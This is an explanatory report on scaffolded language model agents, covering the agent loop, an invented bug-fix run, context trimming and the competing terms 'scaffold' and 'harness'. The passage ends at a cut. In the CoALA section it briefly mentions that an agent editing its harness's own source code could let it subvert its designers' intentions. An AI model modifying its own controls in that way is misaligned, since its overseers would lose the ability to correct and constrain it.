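# Scaffolded language model agents: what they are called, what the names mean and what depends on them

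## What is a language model agent made of?

A language model agent combines a language model with ordinary software that can turn the model's text into actions, such as changing a file, searching the web or sending a message. The language model is a large network trained on text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, it produces an answer and stops. The surrounding software carries out the commands in the answer, adds the results to a record and calls the model again, sometimes dozens of times, until the task is done or the run reaches a limit. Two well-known examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and repair computer programs.

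The people who build, test and regulate these systems have no settled vocabulary for them. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), warns that many of the terms lack an agreed definition and that different software packages use the same word differently. Here, "language model agent" means the whole system, and "harness" means everything in it except the model. Common usage supports this meaning of "harness". Hugging Face quotes the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "agentic harness" for the layer that provides tools and manages what the model sees. Both definitions are still open to dispute. Some authors use "harness" for only one part of the surrounding software and call another part the scaffold, and some require more than a model in a loop before they call a system an agent.

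### The model

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, y = LM(c), that takes a context c and returns an output y. The context can include images or video, but text is enough to explain how an agent works. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes what happens during one call. Software translates the text into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The network produces new tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text.

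When a call ends, the model keeps nothing from it. Training set the network's internal numbers, and a call doesn't change them. For a second call to build on the first, the harness has to include the contents of the first. Codex does this by sending the conversation so far with every request, including earlier commands and their results. Each model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, limits how much a harness can resend. Bolin points out that input and output share this window.

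The model also cannot act by itself. If it outputs `delete report.txt`, the file remains until another program reads that text and deletes it. A tool is a function that the harness can run at the model's request. The harness lists its tools in the context. Codex's shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, is listed with a name, a one-line description and parameters such as the command, the working directory and a time limit. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request, the harness runs the function and puts the result into the next context.

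### The loop

A harness therefore has to keep the record and carry out the requests. In outline:

```
record = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]
repeat at most 20 times:
    context = build_context(record)      # select, trim or summarise
    output  = model(context)             # text in, text out
    add output to record
    request = parse(output)              # does it ask for a tool?
    if there is no request: return output
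    if allowed(request): result = run(request)
    else: result = "permission denied"
    add result to record
return "step limit reached"
```

This is the agent loop, and real products follow the same basic pattern. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all of them for coding, and found variations on the same cycle of model call and action. The smallest, a research system called mini-SWE-agent, implements this cycle in roughly a hundred lines of Python with a single tool, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the additional code in the large products serves other purposes, such as safety checks, user interfaces and connections to other programs. (For Claude Code, the researchers used a source snapshot that circulated publicly in March 2026, which they call the weakest link in their study because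 the product has changed considerably since.) Aider, one of the eleven, fits the pattern loosely. Its model requests no tools; the harness applies the edits it finds in the model's output, runs checks, and calls the model again with any errors, by default up to three times.

The loop can also go into symbols, following Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Let s be the state of the agent at some step: the text on record plus any memory that the harness keeps elsewhere. Let π stand for the model and H for the rule by which the harness updates the state. One pass through the loop is then:

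```
c(s)                  the harness builds a context from the state
a ~ π( · | c(s))      the model returns an action
o                     the environment returns an observation
s′ = H(s, a, o)       the harness computes the next state
```

The tilde means that the action is sampled from a probability distribution, so the same context can yield different actions on different runs. The environment is whatever the tools read or change, such as a disk or a website. Its state is separate from s, and the model gets information about it only through o.

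In this notation, π takes c(s) as its input, never s itself, so anything the harness leaves out of c(s) cannot affect π's output at that step. Zhang and colleagues call the harness the controller of the system and base a strong claim about test scores on that. The four lines alone do not establish the claim, since they are equally true of an agent whose model does nearly all the useful work.

### A date bug, repaired in five calls

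The following run is invented but follows the pattern of a bug fix in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. A small firm's billing program makes each invoice due one month after its date. The user types: "Invoices dated 31 January crash the program. Fix it so that all the tests pass." The harness provides two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. It allows twenty model calls and tries to keep the context under 16,000 tokens, a limit that is tiny by current standards but makes the trimming visible. The instructions, tool descriptions and user's message take up 3,000 tokens.

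On the first call the model writes, "I should see the failure before changing anything," followed by a request to run `pytest -x`, a command that runs the program's tests and stops at the first failure. The quoted sentence is an example of chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before an action or an answer. The harness stores that sentence but doesn't act on it. It parses the request, finds `pytest` on its list of permitted commands, runs it and captures 9,000 tokens of output. Most of the output is irrelevant warnings, but the line `ValueError: day is out of range for month` appears near the end. The harness adds all of the output to the record.

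The second context is therefore about 12,000 tokens long. The model writes that the error comes from the file `dates.py` and requests its contents. The harness reads the file from disk and adds it to the record, another 2,000 tokens. Among them are these two lines:

```
def due_date(d):
    return d.replace(month=d.month + 1)
```

The function raises the month by one and leaves the day alone, so 31 January becomes 31 February. On the third call the model reasons that such an invoice should fall due on the last day of the shorter month. It requests an edit and a fresh test run. The edit imports Python's calendar module and replaces the faulty line with two others:

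```
    last = calendar.monthrange(d.year, d.month + 1)[1]
    return d.replace(month=d.month + 1, day=min(d.day, last))
```

The harness confirms that the line to be replaced occurs exactly once in the file, then writes the change to disk and runs the tests. The January test passes, but the next test, which uses an invoice dated in December, fails in the same function with `bad month number 13; must be 1-12`. The original code had this fault too, but the first test run stopped before reaching the December test.

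The record is now about 23,000 tokens long, well over the budget. When the record exceeds the budget, the harness replaces the oldest tool output longer than 5,000 tokens with the note `[old output removed]`. Here it removes the first test log, which shrinks the context to 14,000 tokens. Context management is how the harness controls what enters, stays in and leaves the context window.

With the fourth context the model has the file, its own earlier edit and the complaint about month 13. It writes that December has to roll over into January of the next year, and requests a second edit and another test run:

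```
    year, month = d.year + d.month // 12, d.month % 12 + 1
    last = calendar.monthrange(year, month)[1]
    return d.replace(year=year, month=month, day=min(d.day, last))
```

The harness makes the change and runs the tests, which all pass. Since the new log is again 9,000 tokens long, the harness deletes the second log by the same rule. On the fifth call, the model returns two sentences of plain text saying that end-of-month and December invoices now get correct due dates and that the tests pass. The parser finds no tool request in the text, so the harness shows it to the user and stops, with fifteen calls left.

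### Where harnesses differ

Almost every step that ordinary code took in that run was a design choice, and existing products choose differently.

The invented harness used a rule to trim old logs from its record. According to Barbaste and colleagues, seven of their eleven systems use a more elaborate method called compaction. When the record reaches a threshold, the harness has a model summarize it and continues from the summary. Google's Gemini CLI does this when the history fills half of the model's limit, and keeps the most recent 30 percent word for word. Claude Code, in the snapshot that Barbaste and colleagues read, does it when about 13,000 tokens remain. Mini-SWE-agent never trims and relies on a large window. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw as checking for overflow right after each tool result.

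Summaries can leave out important details. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that compaction may remove detailed instructions from early in a conversation, and advises them to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads every session. If the user in the example had added "do not touch the invoice templates" and a summary had dropped it, the model's input at the fourth call would not have included that rule. The model could then have changed the templates even if it reliably follows instructions it can see. Removing text from the model's input doesn't have to delete it permanently. OpenHands, an open-source agent, keeps a full log of events on disk and builds the model's input from it, so it leaves s intact and trims only c(s).

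Trimming the context can also increase computation. Each call resends the conversation, so the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as Bolin concedes. Providers reduce the resulting computation with prompt caching. If a new context begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that part. Deleting the first test log breaks the match near the top. In the fourth call of the example, the provider could then reuse 3,000 tokens and would have to process about 11,000. With the log left in place, it would have to process only the 9,000 or so new ones, even though the context would be longer. Codex's developers therefore avoid rewriting earlier messages, and when a setting changes mid-conversation they append a notice at the end.

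Harnesses also differ in whether they pass the model's chain of thought to the next call. Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form, along with a readable summary. Gemini CLI leaves the reasoning out of the stored history. With Gemini CLI's approach, the model in the fourth call could have seen its faulty edit and the resulting error, but not the reasoning that led to the edit.

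*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that before running a tool request, a harness can validate its arguments, apply policy rules or wait for a human to approve it. The run can continue after a refusal. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives the rejection as though it were the tool's result, and its next output typically tries another route or reports that it could not proceed. If the model's output hits its length limit in the middle of a request, the fragment may still look like a valid command. Pi, a deliberately small open-source agent, does not run any tool request from an output that was cut off in this way.

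A run usually ends when the model produces an output with no tool request, so the model largely decides when to stop. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on the number of turns unless the developer adds one, and Pi has no cap at all. Gemini CLI ends a session after 100 turns by default and also stops after five identical tool calls. OpenCode, another open-source agent, asks the user what to do after three identical calls. Limits are crude protection against runs that go on too long, since a cap of three calls would have ended the date-bug run with a half-repaired file on the disk. Hermes, from the company Nous Research, guards against stopping too early. If the model has changed code and tries to finish without having run a check, the harness treats the final answer as another step and continues the run.

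An agent can also use sub-agents, which the example didn't need because the bug was in a single file. Suppose that the firm's program did date arithmetic in forty files, and the user wanted every similar fault found. Reading them all would fill the context window. The model could instead request a sub-agent. The harness would then start a second agent loop with its own context and the task of finding every place that adds one to a month. The sub-agent would read the forty files and return, say, a list of six suspicious lines, and only that list would enter the main record. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sub-agents as working this way, keeping their intermediate tool calls out of the main context and returning a summary at the end.

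*Beyond the Model* (2026) lists coordination and communication overhead among the drawbacks of delegation. Barbaste and colleagues found that coding agents delegate mostly to search a program in parallel, and much less to write code in parallel. The main loop uses a sub-agent much like any other tool, sending a request and getting text back. In Pan and colleagues' system, the agent starts a sub-agent by launching another copy of itself from its terminal, as it would launch any program, so it has no separate tool for delegation.

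## What were these systems first called, and what did each name stress?

In the spring of 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT became the favorite example of a language model working in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the program had the model split it into subtasks, work on them, sometimes using other software, and decide when each was done well enough. Within about ten weeks, writers on the forum LessWrong had classed AutoGPT as an agentized LLM (large language model), a scaffolded LLM, a language model cognitive architecture and a language agent. By then, researchers had been building related systems for a year and had their own names for them.

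### Names from the research papers

One of the first of these systems was MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. The company AI21 Labs introduced it in May 2022 to handle questions that language models answered badly. A trained model has no access to today's exchange rate or the names in a company's client database, and the models of that time gave confident wrong answers to four-digit sums. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a router, a specialized neural network that sends each question to the module best suited to answer it, such as a calculator, a database or a smaller language model. The large general model is another module, which gets the questions that fit none of the others.

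The main MRKL experiment tested how well a language model could pass arithmetic problems to a calculator. The researchers trained a model to extract the numbers and the operation from a question, using only one-digit sums. The system then scored 100 percent on additions of up to nine digits, while GPT-3 alone got 9 percent of five-digit additions right. But accuracy fell to 16 percent when the model was trained on numerals and tested on numbers spelled out as words. The calculator's arithmetic was always correct, so every error came from passing it the wrong input. The name MRKL stresses this division of labor much more than repetition. One module's output can go to another module, but a system that answers in a single step is still a complete MRKL system.

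Two months later Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, proposed a mathematical description. A cascade is a probabilistic program whose variables include strings of text sampled from a language model. Let Q be a question, T a "thought" that the model writes on the way, and A the answer. Then:

```
p(A | Q) = Σ_T  p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q)
```

The probability of an answer is the sum, over every possible thought, of the probability of that thought times the probability of the answer given the thought. No system can compute this for all possible strings, so real systems use one likely thought, or sample several and keep the most common answer. Tools such as a calculator or a web browser are calls written into the program. In a preliminary trial, Google's LaMDA model played both sides of Twenty Questions and solved 29 percent of the tasks.

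"Cascade" stresses chance. If the user in the date-bug example ran the agent again, the model might write a different thought on the third call and so propose a different edit. But the name doesn't distinguish sampling a sentence from running a command, and discarding a bad sample doesn't restore a file that a command deleted.

In *Augmented Language Models*, Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) stressed the model. They treat reasoning and tools as ways to get more useful text into the context before the model predicts what comes next. They define a tool as an external module whose output goes into the model's context, and reserve "act" for using a tool that affects the world. By that definition, reading `dates.py` is only tool use, while editing it is also an act. They acknowledge that they sometimes call any tool call an action, and warn that people in the field use the same technical terms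 with different intents. The name "augmented language model" implies that everything outside the model is secondary. That is reasonable when a model uses a calculator once, but less so when the added code decides what the model sees at every call.

Other researchers thought of the whole system as a program. *Iterated Decomposition* used the phrase "compositional language model programs" in January 2023. Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues defined the idea more strictly in *Large Language Model Programs* that May. In their design, the program tracks the state of the task, and each call to the model contains only the information needed for that step.

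Schlag and colleagues' example program answers yes-or-no questions from a large pile of paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. When they asked the model, OPT-175B, whether a given paragraph was relevant, it was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then had the program rank the paragraphs by how probable the model made the question when it followed each one. Out of a hundred paragraphs, the right one came first 79 percent of the time. They point out that the model has no access to the probabilities of its own outputs, so the surrounding code had to do the ranking. The whole program beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting by 6.4 percent.

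Such a system is a workflow, meaning that code fixes the order of the steps, and "LLM program" describes it well. The name fits the date-bug run less well, because no code specified running the tests first and opening `dates.py` second.

### The scaffolded LLM as a computer

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave "scaffolded LLM" its usual definition in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, an essay published on 11 April 2023. Millidge (2023) applied the term to systems that "wrap a programmatic scaffold around an LLM core" and chain several LLM calls together to do what a single prompt cannot. He avoided the rival word "agentized" because a program that summarizes a book piece by piece has a scaffold but isn't an agent.

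The scaffolding metaphor was older. *What is scaffolding?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a building with structures put up around it, says its origin in AI is unclear, and cites the paper on PromptChainer, a visual tool for linking prompts, as an early use. The word had at least one other sense at the time. For Mialon and colleagues, a scaffold could be a set phrase in the text, such as "Follow-up question:", that makes the answer easier for a program to parse.

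Millidge's main idea was that builders of these systems had reinvented the general-purpose computer, with text in place of bits. He matched each part of such a system to a part of a computer. The last column applies his scheme to the date-bug agent.

| Part of a computer | Millidge's counterpart | In the date-bug run |
|---|---|---|
| Processor (CPU) | The language model | The model, called five times |
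| Working memory (RAM) | The prompt and context | Up to about 16,000 tokens |
| Disk | A database that finds stored text by similarity of meaning | None |
| Memory-controller firmware | Rules for when to fetch which memory | None; the rule for removing old logs is the nearest thing |
| Drivers | Plugins and similar connections to the outside | The shell and editing tools |
| Program | The scaffolding code that chains the calls | The agent loop |

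The firm's own files don't appear in the "disk" row because they lie outside the agent, which reaches them through its tools.

He estimated the machine's performance. He likened GPT-4's context of about 8,000 tokens to a home computer of the early 1980s. To measure speed, he invented a unit called the natural language operation, equal to roughly 100 generated tokens. He estimated that GPT-4 performs about one per second, while an ordinary processor performs billions of operations per second. He conceded that the comparison is unfair, since a single natural language operation might summarize a document.

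The analogy is stronger on economics than on arithmetic. A model is like hardware because it is expensive to make, takes months to replace and is hard to repair once released, while scaffolding code is like software because almost anyone can change it in an afternoon. Millidge expected the two to separate more cleanly over time, until switching models required little more than changing the address a program calls. He admitted that this was rarely the case in 2023, since programs were full of prompts and workarounds suited to one model.

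He also explained where the comparison fails. A processor adding two numbers produces the one correct output every time, whereas "Summarize this log" has many acceptable outputs, and a model may return a bad summary or give different results on identical inputs. These errors accumulate, so if five calls in a chain each succeed independently 90 percent of the time, all five succeed only 59 percent of the time. Millidge therefore thought that such computers would need some equivalent of error-correcting codes. In the date-bug run, the firm's tests served this purpose when the December test exposed the faulty edit from the third call.

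The computer analogy has another weakness, which matters more for agents. A processor carries out a program's instructions. In the date-bug run, those instructions amounted to "call the model, parse the output, run the request", and the output of the model, the supposed processor, determined the order of the real work. Millidge's remark that a prompt has no principled boundary between instructions and data partly explains this. The model's edit from the third call enters the fourth context as data and then influences the output much as an instruction would. Still, the analogy suits a book summarizer better than it suits AutoGPT.

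### "Agentized", "cognitive architecture", "agent"

A few days before Millidge's essay, Seth Herd responded to AutoGPT and a similar program, BabyAGI, in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023). He admitted that "agentized" was a neologism and that it rested on a loose idea of agency, "things that flexibly pursue goals". The name stresses the change from a model that only answers prompts to a system that pursues goals.

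Herd called the model the "central cognitive engine" of such a system. He said the loop around it added executive function (control of one's own thinking, such as setting subgoals and checking progress), reflection and a memory for past events. The first version of BabyAGI took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all of its code. Herd was struck by how little work this took and therefore expected fast improvement, though he described the existing programs as limited and error-prone. His interest was alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and he thought agents that reason in English would be easier to inspect.

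On 18 April he followed up with a new term, "language model cognitive architecture". A cognitive architecture is a computational model of several mental capacities, such as memory, perception and decision-making, that work together. The new name therefore shifted the emphasis from the pursuit of goals to the parts added to the model.

Fowler tried to organize the terms in *Scaffolded LLMs* (June 2023). He widened Millidge's definition to include systems with several models, such as SwiftSage, which gives easy decisions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Within this class he defined a subclass, language agents, borrowing the term from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein. A language agent has a scaffold that makes goal-directed behavior possible and uses it to pursue goals. AutoGPT meets both conditions. A system that has such a scaffold but fails to act like an agent doesn't qualify, and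 Fowler called it a "broken language agent".

The two-level scheme is clearer than anything before it, but its lower boundary is vague. Fowler's simplest scaffolded LLM is code that adds "Let's think step by step" to a user's question. That takes one call to the model, while the definition he had just quoted requires a number of calls. At the other extreme, he suggested that a simulated town in which a separate language agent plays each resident could count as a single scaffolded LLM. It would therefore be correct to count either one scaffolded LLM in that town or dozens. The second condition for agents also makes classification depend on behavior, which nobody can determine from the source code alone.

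Herd replied under Fowler's post that he now favored "language model agent". He still thought "language model cognitive architecture" was more precise, but found it less intuitive, and he suggested "LLM+" for the broad category of additions to models. This report also uses "language model agent" as its working name. The term names the main component and the kind of behavior without implying a theory of how the model produces that behavior. Its drawback is that it leaves out the harness.

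### CoALA, a shared vocabulary

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) complained in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* that individual papers used their own terms for the inner workings of agents, such as "tool use", "grounding" and "actions", which made it hard to compare agents or see how they were changing over time. They proposed a common framework, CoALA, and took its parts from an older tradition in AI.

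That tradition began with production systems. A production is a rule with a condition and an action. In an example from Newell and Simon's 1972 book, a thermostat turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. These rules originally rewrote strings of symbols, as in XYZ → XWZ. Several rules can apply at once, so a system also needs control flow to determine which one to use. Cognitive architectures such as Soar added memories, senses and a decision procedure.

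Sumers and colleagues point out that a language model also rewrites strings. It turns a prompt X into X followed by a continuation Y, and it does so with some probability:

```
X ⇝ X Y      with probability P(Y | X)
```

Unlike handwritten rules, which people can read but which cover only the situations their designer foresaw, a language model's "rules" cover almost any text but lie in billions of parameters that no one can read. If language models resemble production systems, the controls that researchers built around production systems may also work around language models. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that this is an argument from analogy. It suggests designs but doesn't prove that a model works like Soar inside.

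CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its actions and its decision procedure. Working memory holds what is active in the current cycle, such as goals, recent observations and intermediate results. It persists between calls, and the harness builds each prompt from part of it. The other three kinds of memory are long-term: episodic memory stores experience from earlier cycles, semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and the agent itself, and procedural memory contains the know-how in the model's parameters and the agent's code.

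Actions are external or internal. External actions, which CoALA calls grounding, affect or consult the outside world, including websites, robots and people. Internal actions work on memory. Retrieval reads from long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning uses the model to produce new content in working memory from what is already there. Learning writes to long-term memory, which can mean saving a note or retraining the model.

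The decision procedure connects these parts in a repeated cycle:

```
repeat:
    plan, using retrieval and reasoning as needed:
        propose     one or more candidate actions
        evaluate    give each candidate a value
        select      choose one, or reject them all and propose again
    execute the chosen grounding or learning action
    observe the result and put it into working memory
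```

Most of the date-bug run fits this scheme easily. The record of messages and results is the working memory. The model's sentence about seeing the failure first is a reasoning action, and running `pytest`, reading `dates.py` and editing it are grounding actions. The agent has no episodic memory, because nothing from earlier sessions is available to it, and no separate store of facts. Its procedural memory is the model's parameters and the harness code, neither of which changes. It therefore does no retrieval or learning. Saving the note "check December when changing months" for later sessions would be learning.

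On each call the model proposes one action and the harness executes it if the permission check allows, so little happens between proposal and execution. The harness could instead have asked, on the third call, for three ways to handle an invoice dated 31 January. The model might have proposed the last day of February, a date thirty days later, and 3 March, which carries the surplus days over. A further call could have evaluated the three against the firm's rule that invoices fall due one month after their date, and the harness could have selected the first. During the evaluation, the model might also have traced each edit through a December invoice and caught the missing change of year before any test ran. Working this way would take more calls for every step.

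Sumers and colleagues use this vocabulary to compare agents that had looked unrelated. SayCan, a kitchen robot, chooses among 551 fixed skills by giving each one a value, and performs no internal actions. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, uses all four kinds of action and saves successful routines as code for later use. Tree of Thoughts, a puzzle solver, searches through many lines of reasoning before submitting its answer, which is its only external action. ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, proposes one action at a time and skips evaluation and selection. The date-bug agent is therefore a ReAct-type agent, even if its developers call it something else.

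Some parts of current harnesses have no clear place in CoALA. Having the model summarize the record counts as a reasoning action. Deleting an old log by a fixed rule has a similar effect on working memory, but the model takes no part and CoALA has no name for the step. Sumers and colleagues noted that researchers had barely studied modifying and deleting memories.

The line between memory and environment also shifts in CoALA. Sumers and colleagues describe systems that look things up in Wikipedia as reading from a semantic memory, yet they class ReAct, which also queries Wikipedia, as having no semantic memory and treat the site as part of its environment. Similarly, the editing tool in the example performs a grounding action when it edits `dates.py`, but would perform learning if it edited the harness's own source code. Sumers and colleagues consider this kind of learning especially risky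 because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. CoALA therefore describes a design well once someone has drawn the agent's boundary, but helps less with deciding where to draw it.

### Do the cognitive names fit?

Names like "episodic memory" create expectations based on psychology, so people who build cognitive architectures are well placed to check whether a system meets them. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) does this for two well-known systems. Laird co-created the cognitive architecture Soar.

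Wray and colleagues compared ReAct with a pattern common in older architectures, in which an agent observes, decides and acts. ReAct matched much of this pattern but had no explicit commitment step. In the older systems, a candidate plan becomes a commitment only through a separate step, and the agent can later reconsider it. A ReAct model writes some reasoning and then an action, without marking any plan as adopted. Wray and colleagues left open whether adding a commitment step would improve ReAct's results, and did not test it.

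Their second case was Generative Agents, the simulated town that Fowler also discussed. Each resident has a store of observations and of reflections on them. Sumers and colleagues class the list of past events as episodic memory and the reflections as semantic memory. Wray and colleagues checked the store as a whole against nine characteristics of episodic memory. It had three in full and three in part and lacked two, and one was unclear. For example, a resident's memories are about itself, but it cannot deliberately try to remember something, and the system cuts experience into fixed blocks, such as every hundred observations, instead of into meaningful episodes. Other people, not the developers of Generative Agents, called the store episodic memory.

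That result doesn't refute CoALA, which defines episodic memory only as stored experience from earlier cycles. It does show that the term can imply more than the definition requires. A developer who reads that an agent has episodic memory may expect it to recall the relevant incident when it returns to a similar situation. Generative Agents retrieves memories by recency, importance and similarity of meaning, which may or may not bring up that incident. The cognitive names seem most useful as a checklist of functions that might be missing, which is how Wray and colleagues use them.

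*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) credits CoALA with a flexible blueprint for a single agent, but finds that it leaves open critical questions about collaboration, human oversight and systems of several agents. In CoALA, a person is part of the external environment and can hold a dialogue with the agent. The vocabulary doesn't distinguish a supervisor who can veto a command from a customer who asks a question, although their roles differ.

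Writers also disagree about the model's place in the architecture. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner explores the idea that models could play some of the roles of inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that helps people solve problems. On this view the model is one component that makes the others more flexible, which is a smaller role than the engine Herd describes.

### A program that happens to call models

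One commenter on Fowler's post objected to naming these systems after the model. Programs constantly make system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file, but nobody calls such a program a "scaffolded system call". The commenter argued that an arrangement of model calls is likewise "a program in the usual sense that describes what the whole thing does", and that it only incidentally uses models for some of its steps. Fowler replied that he was not attached to any terminology and had wanted to stay compatible with existing work.

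The objection fits some of the systems in this section very well. In Schlag and colleagues' question answerer, the code specifies the steps, which are to filter the paragraphs, build chains of reasoning and return an answer. A reader can learn from the code what the system is for and how it proceeds, and that description would still hold if another model replaced OPT-175B. A MRKL system is similar, since a reader can tell from its list of modules what kinds of question it handles.

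The commenter's view is harder to defend for the date-bug agent. Its loop contains nothing about dates, invoices or programming, and the same loop with the same two tools could rename a folder of photographs or write a novel to disk. To find out what the agent does in a given run, one has to read the model's outputs. The model also chose which file to open and which repair to attempt, whereas a system call does what its documentation specifies. Herd's term "engine" fits better here, but if anything it understates the model's role, since an engine does not choose the route.

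After the release of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, Herd wrote that agents had progressed more slowly than he expected, mainly because models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had thought and agents struggled to read web pages without vision. Special training improved the reasoning, and models that take images as input helped with the pages. Both remedies were mostly changes to the model. This is one person's explanation, not a controlled comparison, but it is also hard to reconcile with the view that the model is incidental.

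The commenter still has a point, because a name built on "LLM" makes it easy to credit or blame the model for everything, including what ordinary code did. In the example, the harness determined that a test log could be thrown away, and people can easily overlook that when the name mentions only the model.

### Which names lasted

| Name | Source | Year | What it stresses | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
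| MRKL system | Karpas and colleagues | 2022 | Routing each question to the right module | Repeated action over many steps |
| Language model cascade | Dohan and colleagues | 2022 | Chance, and the structure of the calls | Effects that no one can undo |
| Augmented language model | Mialon and colleagues | 2023 | The model and what it gains | The control that the added code has |
| LLM program | Schlag and colleagues | 2023 | Written code that keeps the state | Choices that the model makes |
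| Scaffolded LLM | Millidge | 2023 | Code that combines many calls | Whether the system is an agent |
| Agentized LLM | Herd | 2023 | The change from answering to pursuing goals | How the surrounding code works |
| Language model cognitive architecture | Herd | 2023 | Added capacities such as memory | Differences from human capacities |
| Language agent | Fowler; Sumers and colleagues | 2023 | Acting through language | The code, and other kinds of scaffolded system |
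| Language model agent | Herd, replying to Fowler | 2023 | The model and its goal-directed behavior | The harness |

"Agent" became the most common name, and by 2026 its usual form was "LLM agent", as in Zhang and colleagues' title and in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026). This is Herd's final choice with the first two words abbreviated. "Agentized" did not catch on, and Herd himself wrote "LLM agents" in his later assessment. MRKL is at least still cited, both in *Graph Engineering* and in *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (October 2026). People probably also cite "cascade", "augmented language model" and "LLM program" as titles more often than they use them to name new systems.

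Cognitive terms have lasted better for the parts of these systems than for the whole. Developers still speak of an agent's memory and planning, but Wray and colleagues call the new systems "Agentic LLM Systems" and keep "cognitive architecture" mainly for Soar and its relatives. "Scaffold" is still in use. Raemon (2025) created the LessWrong tag *AI "Agent" Scaffolds* in March of that year, and it now covers both Millidge's and Fowler's posts. Hugging Face's 2026 glossary also has the word in its title, next to "harness".

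## What is the difference between a scaffold and a harness?

Many authors use "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably, and those who separate them disagree about how they differ. One writer of Hugging Face's glossary heard many explanations of the two words at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, and could not understand why they didn't agree. The explanations differ because some authors classify each part of the software by what it does, some by when it does it, and some by whether it calls the model or the model calls it.

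### Four ways to draw the line

Hugging Face's glossary divides the software by function. Scaffolding is what the model works from: the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), the tool descriptions, the format for the model's requests and the rules for what it remembers from step to step. The harness is the code that calls the model, handles its tool requests and determines when to stop. The distinction matters most when people need to consider the two separately, as in training, where the harness also runs many loops in parallel and feeds the results back to update the model. The glossary is not quite consistent, because it lists context management under scaffolding but, in its entry on context engineering, describes the harness as managing the context throughout the run.

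*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) distinguishes scaffolding from the harness by when each operates. In OpenDev, Bui's open-source coding agent, scaffolding means assembling the agent before the user's first prompt. The program compiles the system prompt, builds the tool descriptions and registers the available sub-agents. The harness does everything after that, including running tools, trimming the context, enforcing safety rules and saving the session.

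A proposal on an online forum distinguishes "tooling" from "scaffolding" by the direction of the call. Tooling is whatever a model can call, and scaffolding is an outer process that calls the model. Both labels are relative to a particular model. In the earlier example of a sub-agent that searches forty files for faulty date arithmetic, the sub-agent's loop is tooling for the main model, which requested the search, and scaffolding for the sub-agent's own model. Programmers make a similar distinction between a library, whose functions their code calls, and a framework, which calls their code. The proposal fits less well when models call each other as equals with no outer process. A memory store can also be both tooling and scaffolding, because the model uses it as a tool and its contents may then determine what the outer process sends next.

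The last approach defines the harness by exclusion, as everything in the agent except the model, and is summed up in the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) takes the formula from Trivedy, whose articles for the software company LangChain popularized it. The paper's list of harness components includes prompts, tools and their descriptions, the logic that controls the loop, and the execution environment, such as a file system or a browser. This definition separates the harness from the model clearly enough, but not from the outside world. If the file system belongs to the harness, then the billing firm's `dates.py` seems to belong to it too. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving out the environment the agent works on, such as the code it is modifying.

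The parts of the date-bug agent get these labels:

| Part | By function | By time | By direction of call | By exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Scaffold | Scaffold | Neither; scaffolding sends them | Harness |
| Tool descriptions | Scaffold | Scaffold | Neither; scaffolding sends them | Harness |
| Parser that finds tool requests | Scaffold | Harness | Scaffolding | Harness |
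| Rule for removing old logs | Scaffold | Harness | Scaffolding | Harness |
| Check against the permitted commands | Harness | Harness | Scaffolding | Harness |
| Loop, with its limit of twenty calls | Harness | Harness | Scaffolding | Harness |
| Code of the shell and editing tools | Unclear | Harness, when it runs | Tooling | Harness |

No part has the same label under every definition. Some of these differences are trivial, since the forum proposal doesn't use the word "harness" and the formula doesn't use "scaffold". Comparing the definitions based on function and time is more informative, because each uses both words. They give the same labels to the instructions, the tool descriptions, the permission check and the loop, but different labels to the parser and the rule for old logs.

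If the agent's developers replaced the log rule with model-written summaries and reported that they had changed only the scaffold, a reader who uses Hugging Face's definition would understand them correctly. A reader who uses Bui's definition would expect a new system prompt or new tool descriptions, and would assume that the agent still trimmed its context in the same way.

Barbaste and colleagues regard the two words as near-synonyms, but where a distinction is useful, they use "scaffold" for the structural code, such as the loop, and "harness" for the finished product that contains that code. Placing the loop in the scaffold reverses Hugging Face's usage.

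### Why the division by time breaks down

Gertler and colleagues object that agents reassemble or extend a scaffold's contents during a run, so the harness keeps recomputing the scaffold.

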